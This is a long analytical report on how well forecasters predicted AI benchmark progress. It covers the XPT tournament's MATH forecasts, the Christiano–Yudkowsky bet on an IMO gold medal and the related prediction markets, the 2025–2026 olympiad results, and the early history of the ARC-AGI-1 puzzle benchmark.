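A larger group forecast MATH over the same months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and was mainly about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The organisers also asked about nearer events, including benchmark scores, to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future.

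The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

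Paying people for accuracy works poorly when a question concerns the year 2100. The tournament therefore also offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Despite the money, few people changed their minds about the long-run risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The comments under that announcement help explain why. One participant spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by then having forgotten the details. Teams had a dozen or so members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

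The superforecasters did change their minds about MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% was already public when most of them answered, since the typical first-stage forecast dates from July. Most of them probably hadn't heard about Minerva, because otherwise their forecast would mean they were 95% confident that two more years of work would add less than five points. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because the experts had heard about Minerva.

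By the final stage, in October, the superforecasters' 95th percentile had risen to between 89% and 95%. This range follows from a comparison Steinhardt made in August 2023, when the Metaculus median for 2024 was 88.9%. Metaculus then gave a 25% chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance of a score above the experts' 95th percentile of 95%. One forecaster cited the failed 2021 forecasts as a warning against underestimating progress again.

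The increase of more than 30 points in three months was a large but reasonable revision. It suggests that the first-stage forecast mostly measures whether superforecasters had seen the latest paper, and is weak evidence of how they judge the pace of AI. Those who believed the record was still 6.9% were in the same position as the 2021 crowd and made about the same mistake.

The final expert forecast had a median of 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt gave for 2024 at around the same time. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, a little higher than the experts', and Metaculus later gave only a 7% chance of a score above 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since people new to forecasting tend to make their intervals too narrow.

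### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Three concerned scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension of long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
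|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These percentages must refer to a range of scores, because the probability of any exact score is close to zero, but the Institute's summary does not define the range. The most natural reading is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, which would put the MATH result at about the 91st percentile for the superforecasters and the 79th for the experts. If the percentages instead refer to a narrow band around the result, they are much weaker evidence of how surprised anyone should have been.

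On the natural reading, every result fell within both groups' 90% intervals, but all of them were on the high side. If the three questions were independent and the forecasters were calibrated, results this high, taken together, would occur about 4% of the time under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 28% of the time under the experts'. These figures come from Fisher's method, a standard way to combine several such probabilities into one. The questions were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the figures imply. It suggests that the superforecasters somewhat underestimated progress, but it doesn't establish much about the experts.

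The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the results on three of them are not enough to conclude that experts should make the forecasts. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant.

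Optimism also made experts' forecasts less accurate for climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide removed directly from the air by machines was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts for MATH are weaker evidence of insight than they appear.

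Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not occur or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

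This is almost the opposite of the result for the MATH forecasts for June 2023, where both rules missed by more than 15 points and people came within six. A no-change rule is hard to beat on whether a rare disaster will happen by 2024, but it works badly for a benchmark that many companies are trying to improve. Averages over such a mixed set of questions are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for AI benchmarks.

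### Calculators and code

In August 2023, a few weeks after the second round of forecasts had come due, a paper reported a score of 84.3% on MATH with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write and run programs. The score was nearly 15 points higher than the June record, and readers of Steinhardt's review immediately disagreed about whether it counted.

The restriction on calculators came only from the 2022 comment under Barnett's question. The written rules allowed a model to write out its working and to train on anything except the test problems, but did not mention calculators. In July 2022, Steinhardt had listed calculators among the likely improvements, and thought there was about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a large lab published a paper on mathematics.

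Besides worrying that a program can simply try many answers, the comment's author pointed out that the competitions behind MATH forbid calculators. The author did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Another reader thought the distinction was artificial, because a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a neural network could in principle contain a part that does the same job. The reply was that exams also forbid certain tools without forbidding mental arithmetic. Both positions are defensible. The 84.3% should count when the question is what AI systems can accomplish, but not when comparing models with students or with earlier models. Forecasters need to know which question they are answering before they give a number.

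The dispute over whether to count scores achieved with code made no difference for the 2021 contest, because the crowd's forecasts were too low under either rule. It could matter for closer forecasts, such as the Metaculus median in July 2022, which was 83% for June 2024. If code counts, a model had scored 84.3% ten months before that date, so the forecast was certainly too low.

### The end of the 2021 contest

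Barnett's question on the best MATH score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%. The community's final median was 95%, but this accuracy is not impressive, because the question stayed open until 1 January 2025 and people could adjust their forecasts as new scores came out.

The result helps settle the original contest, because earlier results set a minimum for the later dates. Metaculus had a separate question for the contest's own dates and still listed it as awaiting resolution in October 2025.

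| Date | Hypermind's forecast in 2021 | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The crowd's forecasts were too low every time. Minerva scored within two points of the crowd's June 2025 forecast three years early. If the crowd's predicted pace of 0.67 a year in log-odds had continued after 2025, scores on MATH would have reached 94.8% in about 2029.

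The four failures are related, though. Minerva's jump alone guaranteed that the forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 would be too low. The forecast for 2025 was less than two points above Minerva's score, so a small further gain was enough to exceed it.

The forecasts that Metaculus users made after the jump are a better test of what people had learned. In July 2022 their medians were 74% for June 2023, 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The June 2023 median was 4.4 points too high. The June 2025 median was at least 6.8 points too low, and the score that exceeded it came at least half a year before that date. Measured in log-odds, the users expected progress to slow, with a gain of 0.54 from June 2023 to June 2024 and 0.41 over the following year. The actual score rose by 2.07 between June 2023 and the end of 2024.

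## Bets on an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. They write proofs, and human experts mark each one out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. A lucky guess is therefore worth much less than on the MATH benchmark.

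About 8% of contestants receive gold medals, so the score needed for gold depends on how well the students do that year. In three of the ten contests before 2025, four complete solutions (28 points) were enough, while the other seven required five. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, so the hardest are normally problems 3 and 6. But some problems that most students can't solve are easy for a computer, and vice versa. The same AI's chance of gold therefore varies a good deal from year to year.

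### What AI could do in late 2021

No AI system was close to a medal in late 2021. The best published score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%, and MATH is much easier than the olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a post in which Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, estimated that the best humans need about one minute for a MATH problem and 100 minutes for an olympiad problem.

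Some researchers were instead training models to write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. This approach had produced some successes, but few people were working on it, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

A former olympiad silver medallist, who had since served on the jury of another hard contest, thought a program could very likely already solve most olympiad geometry with an older method, turning the problems into polynomial equations. The medallist expected the main difficulty to be translating the text of the problem.

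### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI, but they disagree about how abruptly it will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which they would give different odds, and found one about an AI winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. He later said he made this kind of forecast by doubling a Metaculus probability that looked wrong to him, which would put the Metaculus figure at about 8%. Christiano, who had competed at the olympiad, at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs.

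Christiano (2022) set out the final terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the students' time limits at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. He was much less sure of his estimate for lower medals, and guessed 20% for bronze or silver.

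Christiano thought that computers could fairly easily solve geometry problems, inequalities in three variables, and many equations in which the unknown is a function or a whole number. He thought they might also solve problems 1 and 4, usually the easiest of each day. He expected them to fail on the hardest problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), which often need an idea invented for that particular problem.

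A gold medal then depends partly on luck. In a year with several mechanical problems and a cutoff of 28 points, a program could win gold without solving anything that needs much originality. Christiano named 2015 as a good year for machines. The silver medallist who had commented on geometry thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points that year. Most of Christiano's 8% estimate came from the chance of at least one lucky year among the several contests before the deadline.

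Christiano had more trouble defining the hardest problem. He chose problem 6, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This rule could still select a mechanical problem. When a commenter raised this, Christiano estimated a 10% chance that it would select a three-variable inequality at one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would solve it. That route alone gives a 5% chance of success if someone made a serious attempt, which is above his 4% forecast, but he left the forecast unchanged.

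### What the bet was worth

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth.

These stakes are fair because each man expected to gain from them. By their own probabilities, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits, and Christiano 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits. Their disagreement was real but small, at 8 percentage points.

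Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter objected that this was far too much, since neither had spent long on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to advise people to double the weight.

He said in advance how a gold would change his other views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it tested whether people should extrapolate trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

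### Other forecasts from 2022 and 2023

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts for MATH were somewhat low, also predicted when an AI would win olympiad gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the outcome that occurred in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The table shows scores for these forecasts and the two in the bet. The rules and deadlines differ slightly between the tournament and the bet, so small differences in score mean little.

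| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold | Log score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | −5.4 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | −3.6 |
| AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% | −3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | −2.6 |

The superforecasters did worst. They gave gold a 2.3% chance, less than a third of Christiano's probability, although most of them answered after Minerva's jump on MATH. This may be because the tournament asked for a year, so the 2.3% comes from the early tail of a distribution centred well after 2025. A forecaster who thought mainly about the most likely year could easily have neglected that tail.

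One commenter under Christiano's post was more optimistic and gave 30%, based on little more than an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano was not sure, but he thought most AI academics would be closer to his own view, and neither had a survey to support their guess.

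In early 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. Vassar is a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. At those odds, the user must have thought gold more likely than not. He reasoned that proof-checking software gives a model unlimited practice with reliable feedback, much as self-play had for Go programs.

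The bet took most of its terms from a Metaculus question on the same event. That question required a gold-level score on the most recent olympiad, because a model may have seen the solutions to older ones in training. It also required the AI to be open-source, a condition the bet dropped. The results of July 2025 seem to satisfy the bet's terms, but a gold from a company's private model might not have settled the Metaculus question.

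### The market before and after AlphaProof

A reader of Christiano's post set up a market on Manifold. An early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, still well above Yudkowsky's 16%. The trader considered the bet a bargain but disliked having play money locked up for years. Others probably felt the same, so the early price is weak evidence of what traders believed.

The first big success came in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, a silver-level result. That score would have won gold in three of the ten contests up to then.

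People first translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an unknown quantity, the system generated hundreds of possible answers, ruled out most with counterexamples and tried to prove the rest. It solved some problems within minutes but took up to three days on others. The result would therefore have missed the bet's time limit even with a few more points.

AlphaProof also solved problem 6, which almost no student did. Epoch AI describes the proof as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that no human would want to write. But by Christiano's definition, the hardest problem in 2024 was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

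The price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose 20 points when an online article, soon retracted by its publisher, reported the result, and 30 points when DeepMind made its announcement. The two rises may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total increase. The price was 69% after the announcement.

| Date | News | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Market opens | 58%, then 40% |
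| July 2024 | AlphaProof's silver-level score | 69% |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI's reasoning model o1 | about 70% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's stronger model o3 | about 85% |
| Spring 2025 | Language models do badly on a US olympiad | 82% |
| 12 July 2025 | Three days before the contest | 45% |
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI announces a gold-level score | 93% |

OpenAI's o1 could spend longer on harder problems and had no special training for olympiads. Some traders saw it as another route to gold, but the price stayed near 70%. After o3, it rose to about 85%. One trader on Manifold called this "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". Others thought the jump was too large, because o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs and there had been no news about AlphaProof since July.

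In February 2025 a paper reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 42 of the 50 olympiad geometry problems set since 2000. Around then, one trader was willing to bet on a gold medal at up to 91%. Another trader pointed out that the same system had competed in July 2024. Anyone who had raised their estimate after that competition and raised it again because of the paper was counting much of the same success twice.

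Language models then scored below 5% on the 2025 USAMO, the American contest that helps select the US team. One trader on Manifold thought this should make people much less confident that an AI would win gold. Another replied that the market was not limited to language models, and the first agreed that language models had never been the most likely route to gold. The market price was still 82% at one point that spring.

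By 12 July the market's probability of a gold medal had fallen to 45%. No single piece of news explains the fall, but there were several reasons for doubt. DeepMind had said almost nothing about AlphaProof for a year, the system would have to work much faster, and an unlucky set of problems could keep it from winning gold. In July, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided Google released its results. That forecast treated the time limit as unimportant, but the market's traders had to take it into account.

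The price rose after AlphaProof and o3, but then fell away from the eventual outcome, from 85% in January to 45% in July. Those prices give Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.30, where lower is better. One outcome can't show that 45% was unreasonable, but the forecast became less accurate despite an extra half-year of information.

### The gold scores of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind announced its own two days later. Each company's model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. Reuters reported in *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) that these were the first AI systems to reach it.

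OpenAI and DeepMind both used general language models that wrote in ordinary English, an approach the Manifold traders had thought less likely. OpenAI said its model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel. It had trained the model further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about olympiad problems.

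Only Google had officially entered the olympiad, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and The Independent quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its score of 35 points. OpenAI instead had three former olympiad medallists mark each proof independently, and accepted a score only once they all agreed.

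The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too closely. He argued that a team of students might go from missing bronze to reliably winning gold if its leader could give them several days, rewrite the questions, or submit only the best of six attempts. A team that did badly might also withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Tao declined to comment on any AI score whose method had not been disclosed before the contest. His warning matters most for ranking the companies' models against each other or against students. It matters less for the bet, which needed only one valid success and had rules that dealt with several of his concerns.

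In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Wei, who later announced OpenAI's result, to forecast the best MATH score for July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### How the bet and the market settled

Christiano posted rules under the Manifold market before the 2025 contest. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The AI had to exist before 15 July and work within the time limit. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one per problem itself, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Partial credit would not count, but this made no difference because five complete solutions earned exactly the 35 points needed for gold.

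Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The Manifold market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success, and some traders complained that this made yes too likely.

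OpenAI's announcement came four days after the first exam, so the wording didn't matter. One reader at first doubted that the result met the bet's standards, but Yudkowsky won the bit at stake. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

Some copies of the market's page nevertheless show it as resolved N/A, meaning cancelled, on 9 December. The year was 2024, since the notice already appears in a copy from January 2025, half a year before the golds. The notice refers to a second market on the same page. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that some questions also had a version in which people could win real money. The two versions shared a description and comments but traded and resolved separately.

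A user asked on Manifold why the sweepstakes version of this question had closed, and was told that it had been set up in haste and its resolution criteria weren't good enough. The play-money market stayed open. It is the one that reached 45% in July and later resolved to yes.

Such criteria also mattered in another contract. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a market with about $1 million in trading that would pay if an AI won gold by the end of 2025. But under its rules, the outcome depended on two specific prize competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize. After two companies reached the gold-medal score, traders were still buying yes for a tenth of a cent, so they evidently expected the market to resolve to no.

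### Christiano's account of his error

Christiano explained his low probability on the Manifold page shortly before the 2025 contest, when he had not yet lost the bet. He called his first reaction in 2021 much too pessimistic and a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. The choice of question made this worse, because Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. Someone who makes many forecasts will look bad if an opponent chooses which one to test.

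He corrected most of the error within a week by looking at old problems, before any new AI result had appeared, so he didn't consider it an error about the pace of AI. He thought the same bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low. But he attributed most of the miss to fast progress, saying that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

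This defence is reasonable but hard to test. Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so he may have been unlucky. The low forecasts for MATH make bad luck only slightly less convincing as an explanation, because advances in the same kind of language model caused both surprises.

How AI reached gold counts more heavily against him. He had mainly worried that a conventional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points was enough. Most of his 8% therefore went to a scenario that did not occur, and he must have given a considerably lower probability to a general language model scoring 35. He was right, however, that hard combinatorics problems would be the last ones AI could solve.

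### Whether the five solved problems were hard

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem in 2025 | Field | Difficulty | Both models solved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
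| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 olympiad. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 from 2024, which had a difficulty rating of 40, and Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved problem 3 of the 2025 contest in at least one of four tries and came fairly close on two others. The contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have been visible. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had included five problems rated 25 or lower.

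The proofs support this view. Problem 3 can mostly be solved by trying the obvious approach. In problem 1, a human can see that removing one line along the edge of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI, since each model could submit only one proof per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

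The argument is persuasive about the months before the contest, but it was easier to make afterwards. In early July, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3. Epoch AI can fairly reply that this problem 3 was unusually easy, but its forecast covered whatever problem appeared in that position.

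The easy problems did not make 2025 the kind of lucky year that Christiano had worried about, because they were easy for students too. That raised the gold medal cutoff to 35 points, so the models had to solve every problem except the hardest without losing a point. Whatever the models learned between May and July 2025, the forecasts in the bet were made when no system could do anything like that.

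### The hardest problem, and full marks in 2026

Problem 6 was also the hardest problem of 2025 under Christiano's rule. Neither gold-winning model solved it, and Wei said that OpenAI's model had recognised that it did not have a correct solution. By the end of the bet, no AI had met the condition of Christiano's second forecast, to which he had given a 4% chance. He earned no bits for this forecast because he and Yudkowsky had bet only on gold.

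A year later, AI companies claimed full marks. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), had solved all six problems of the 2026 contest in Shanghai. Huawei claimed the same for its system Celia, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

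The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions and that it allowed no human intervention. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also describes the two companies' scores as officially graded. However, the public evidence is mainly the companies' own statements, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score by name.

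The investor Deedy Das reported full marks for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He ran the test himself, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, so his results are weaker evidence than official marks would be. If either of the Chinese scores is correct, an AI solved the hardest problem at the first olympiad after Christiano's forecast expired.

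## Predictions about ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy. Language models failed almost all of them for more than four years. The set was renamed ARC-AGI in 2024, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from two harder successors.

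### One puzzle, solved

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in this style, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     0 2 0         0 0 0         4 0 0
          0 0 0         3 0 0         0 0 5
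          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0

Output    0 2 0         0 0 0         ?
          0 2 0         3 0 0
          0 2 0         3 0 0
```

The first example fits at least two rules. The colour could fill its whole column or spread downwards to the bottom edge. In the second example, the cell above the 3 stays empty, so the colour only spreads downwards. The answer to the test is therefore 4 0 0 in the top row and 4 0 5 in the other two.

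An answer counts only if every cell is right. With ten possible symbols per cell, there are a billion ways to fill even a three-by-three grid, so random guessing scores almost zero.

Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by about age four. Each puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, so that memorising other puzzles does not help. This design follows from his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that definition, a model shows little intelligence when it solves a problem after seeing a million similar ones.

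### The test sets and the prize

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a yearly competition with more than $1 million in prizes. The puzzles came in four sets:

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Practice |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Public leaderboard |
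| Semi-private | 100 | The organisers, and companies whose models they test | Checking scores on the public leaderboard |
| Private | 100 | Only the organisers | Prize competition |

The organisers meant the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they found evidence that the public one was easier. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the program that won a 2020 contest scores 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. One possible reason is that the public puzzles and their solutions are on GitHub, a source of much of language models' training data.

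The grand prize was $500,000 for the first team to score 85% on the private set. Programs had to run without internet access, on limited hardware, within 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Winners had to publish their solution. These rules excluded GPT-4o and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. Knoop promised to raise the prize if no one had beaten the benchmark after three months, and ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) announced an increase to $600,000.

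People could test commercial models on a separate leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub. It had no prizes and allowed internet access, but a run could cost no more than $10,000.

The 85% is roughly a human score, though perhaps a high one. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell relates it to a 2021 experiment in which online workers tried 40 of the training puzzles. On average, 84% of them solved each puzzle. She notes that people would probably do worse on the evaluation puzzles, which are harder. A program might therefore have needed to beat the average person to win.

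### From 0% to 5% in four years

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A straight line through those scores rises 1.25 points a year and reaches 85% in about 2088.

These two scores, which ARC Prize often cites, make language models look somewhat worse than they were. In the organisation's mid-2024 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% on the semi-private puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 5%.

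Other kinds of program had never scored near zero. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and an ensemble of the top two entries solved 31%. By 2023, MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, had reached 34%, which was still the record when ARC Prize began. The best score had therefore risen by about three points in more than three years.

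MindsAI used a language model that it first trained on a very large number of computer-generated puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, the team made variations of the examples and trained the model on those before asking for an answer. This unusual method later became known as test-time training. Chollet said the score fell to 1% or 2% without the training on each test puzzle.

Only language models prompted in the ordinary way scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1. Forecasts of the best score by any method were made when that score was already at least 34%, so they serve here as comparison cases.

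### Chollet's case against scaling

On the day the prize launched, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet described a language model as an "interpolative memory" that stores millions of small programs and responds to a prompt by fetching and running one that fits. In his view, a bigger model with more data has more programs to fetch, which makes it more skilful and useful but not more intelligent.

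To solve an ARC puzzle, a model has to assemble a new program from smaller pieces rather than retrieve one it has stored. Chollet calls this program synthesis, and he thought language models were very poor at it. He did not think the grids themselves confused them, because models trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of those puzzles. He also pointed to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by a fixed number of places. According to Chollet, models could apply the shifts that are common online, such as three or five, but failed at nine.

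Patel replied that older benchmarks such as MATH had also looked hard until models went from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in ten, after which scores rose sharply. He also mentioned Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers using a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. That explanation is hard to test and could account for almost any success.

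In another argument, which mattered more for forecasting, Patel said that many believers in scaling also expected models to need a way to think longer about hard problems, but thought it would be fairly easy to add. Chollet answered that this was not a technical detail but "everything." Both sides thus agreed that size alone would not be enough, but disagreed about how long it would take to add the missing part.

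### What Chollet and Knoop expected

Patel asked whether the biggest model in a year might score 80%. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He said a model trained on millions of similar puzzles might get there by memorising. He gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast. When Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet said "quite possibly, yes", as long as its developers had not tried to anticipate the test in training.

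Knoop did not expect anyone to win the grand prize in 2024 and thought the puzzles would take years to solve. He quoted a former colleague's rule, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". In a simple version of this rule, something that has lasted *t* years has a chance of *s*/(*t* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. ARC was about 4.6 years old, which gives a 10% chance that it would be solved in the following six months. But the rule does not account for effort, which Knoop was about to increase greatly. Patel had found that even experienced machine-learning researchers in his circle had never heard of ARC, but 1,430 teams entered the contest that year.

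Optimists had made vague predictions too. In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024), a sceptic who writes as JWS recalls one from April 2022. Alex Lawsen had said that the idea that AI would struggle with Bongard problems, which resemble ARC puzzles, would "end up looking pretty silly soon". JWS wondered whether two more years of failure had changed Lawsen's mind. Neither "soon" nor "years" specifies a date, so both men could claim to be right for a long time.

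### Greenblatt's 50% with GPT-4o

Two of Patel's friends tried the puzzles on Claude 3 Opus the night before the interview and reported 25% on the public set. One of them seems to have been Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About a week later, Greenblatt published a score of 50% with GPT-4o, which scores 5% or 9% when asked directly for the answer.

Mitchell describes his method in detail. GPT-4o does not draw the answer grid. It writes Python programs that are supposed to turn each input into its output. Greenblatt gave it a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, which showed every grid as an image and in several text formats and included examples of careful reasoning that he had written by hand. He then did the following for each puzzle:

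1. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs and ran them on the example pairs.
2. He picked the 12 most promising programs, showed the model where their outputs went wrong, and collected about 3,000 revised programs.
3. He kept the programs that reproduced all the examples, ran them on the test input and took a vote on the result.

In the invented puzzle above, a program that fills the whole column passes the first example but fails the second, so it is excluded from the vote. Testing programs against the examples eliminates most of the wrong ones without requiring the answer, a check that Minerva's vote on the MATH problems lacked.

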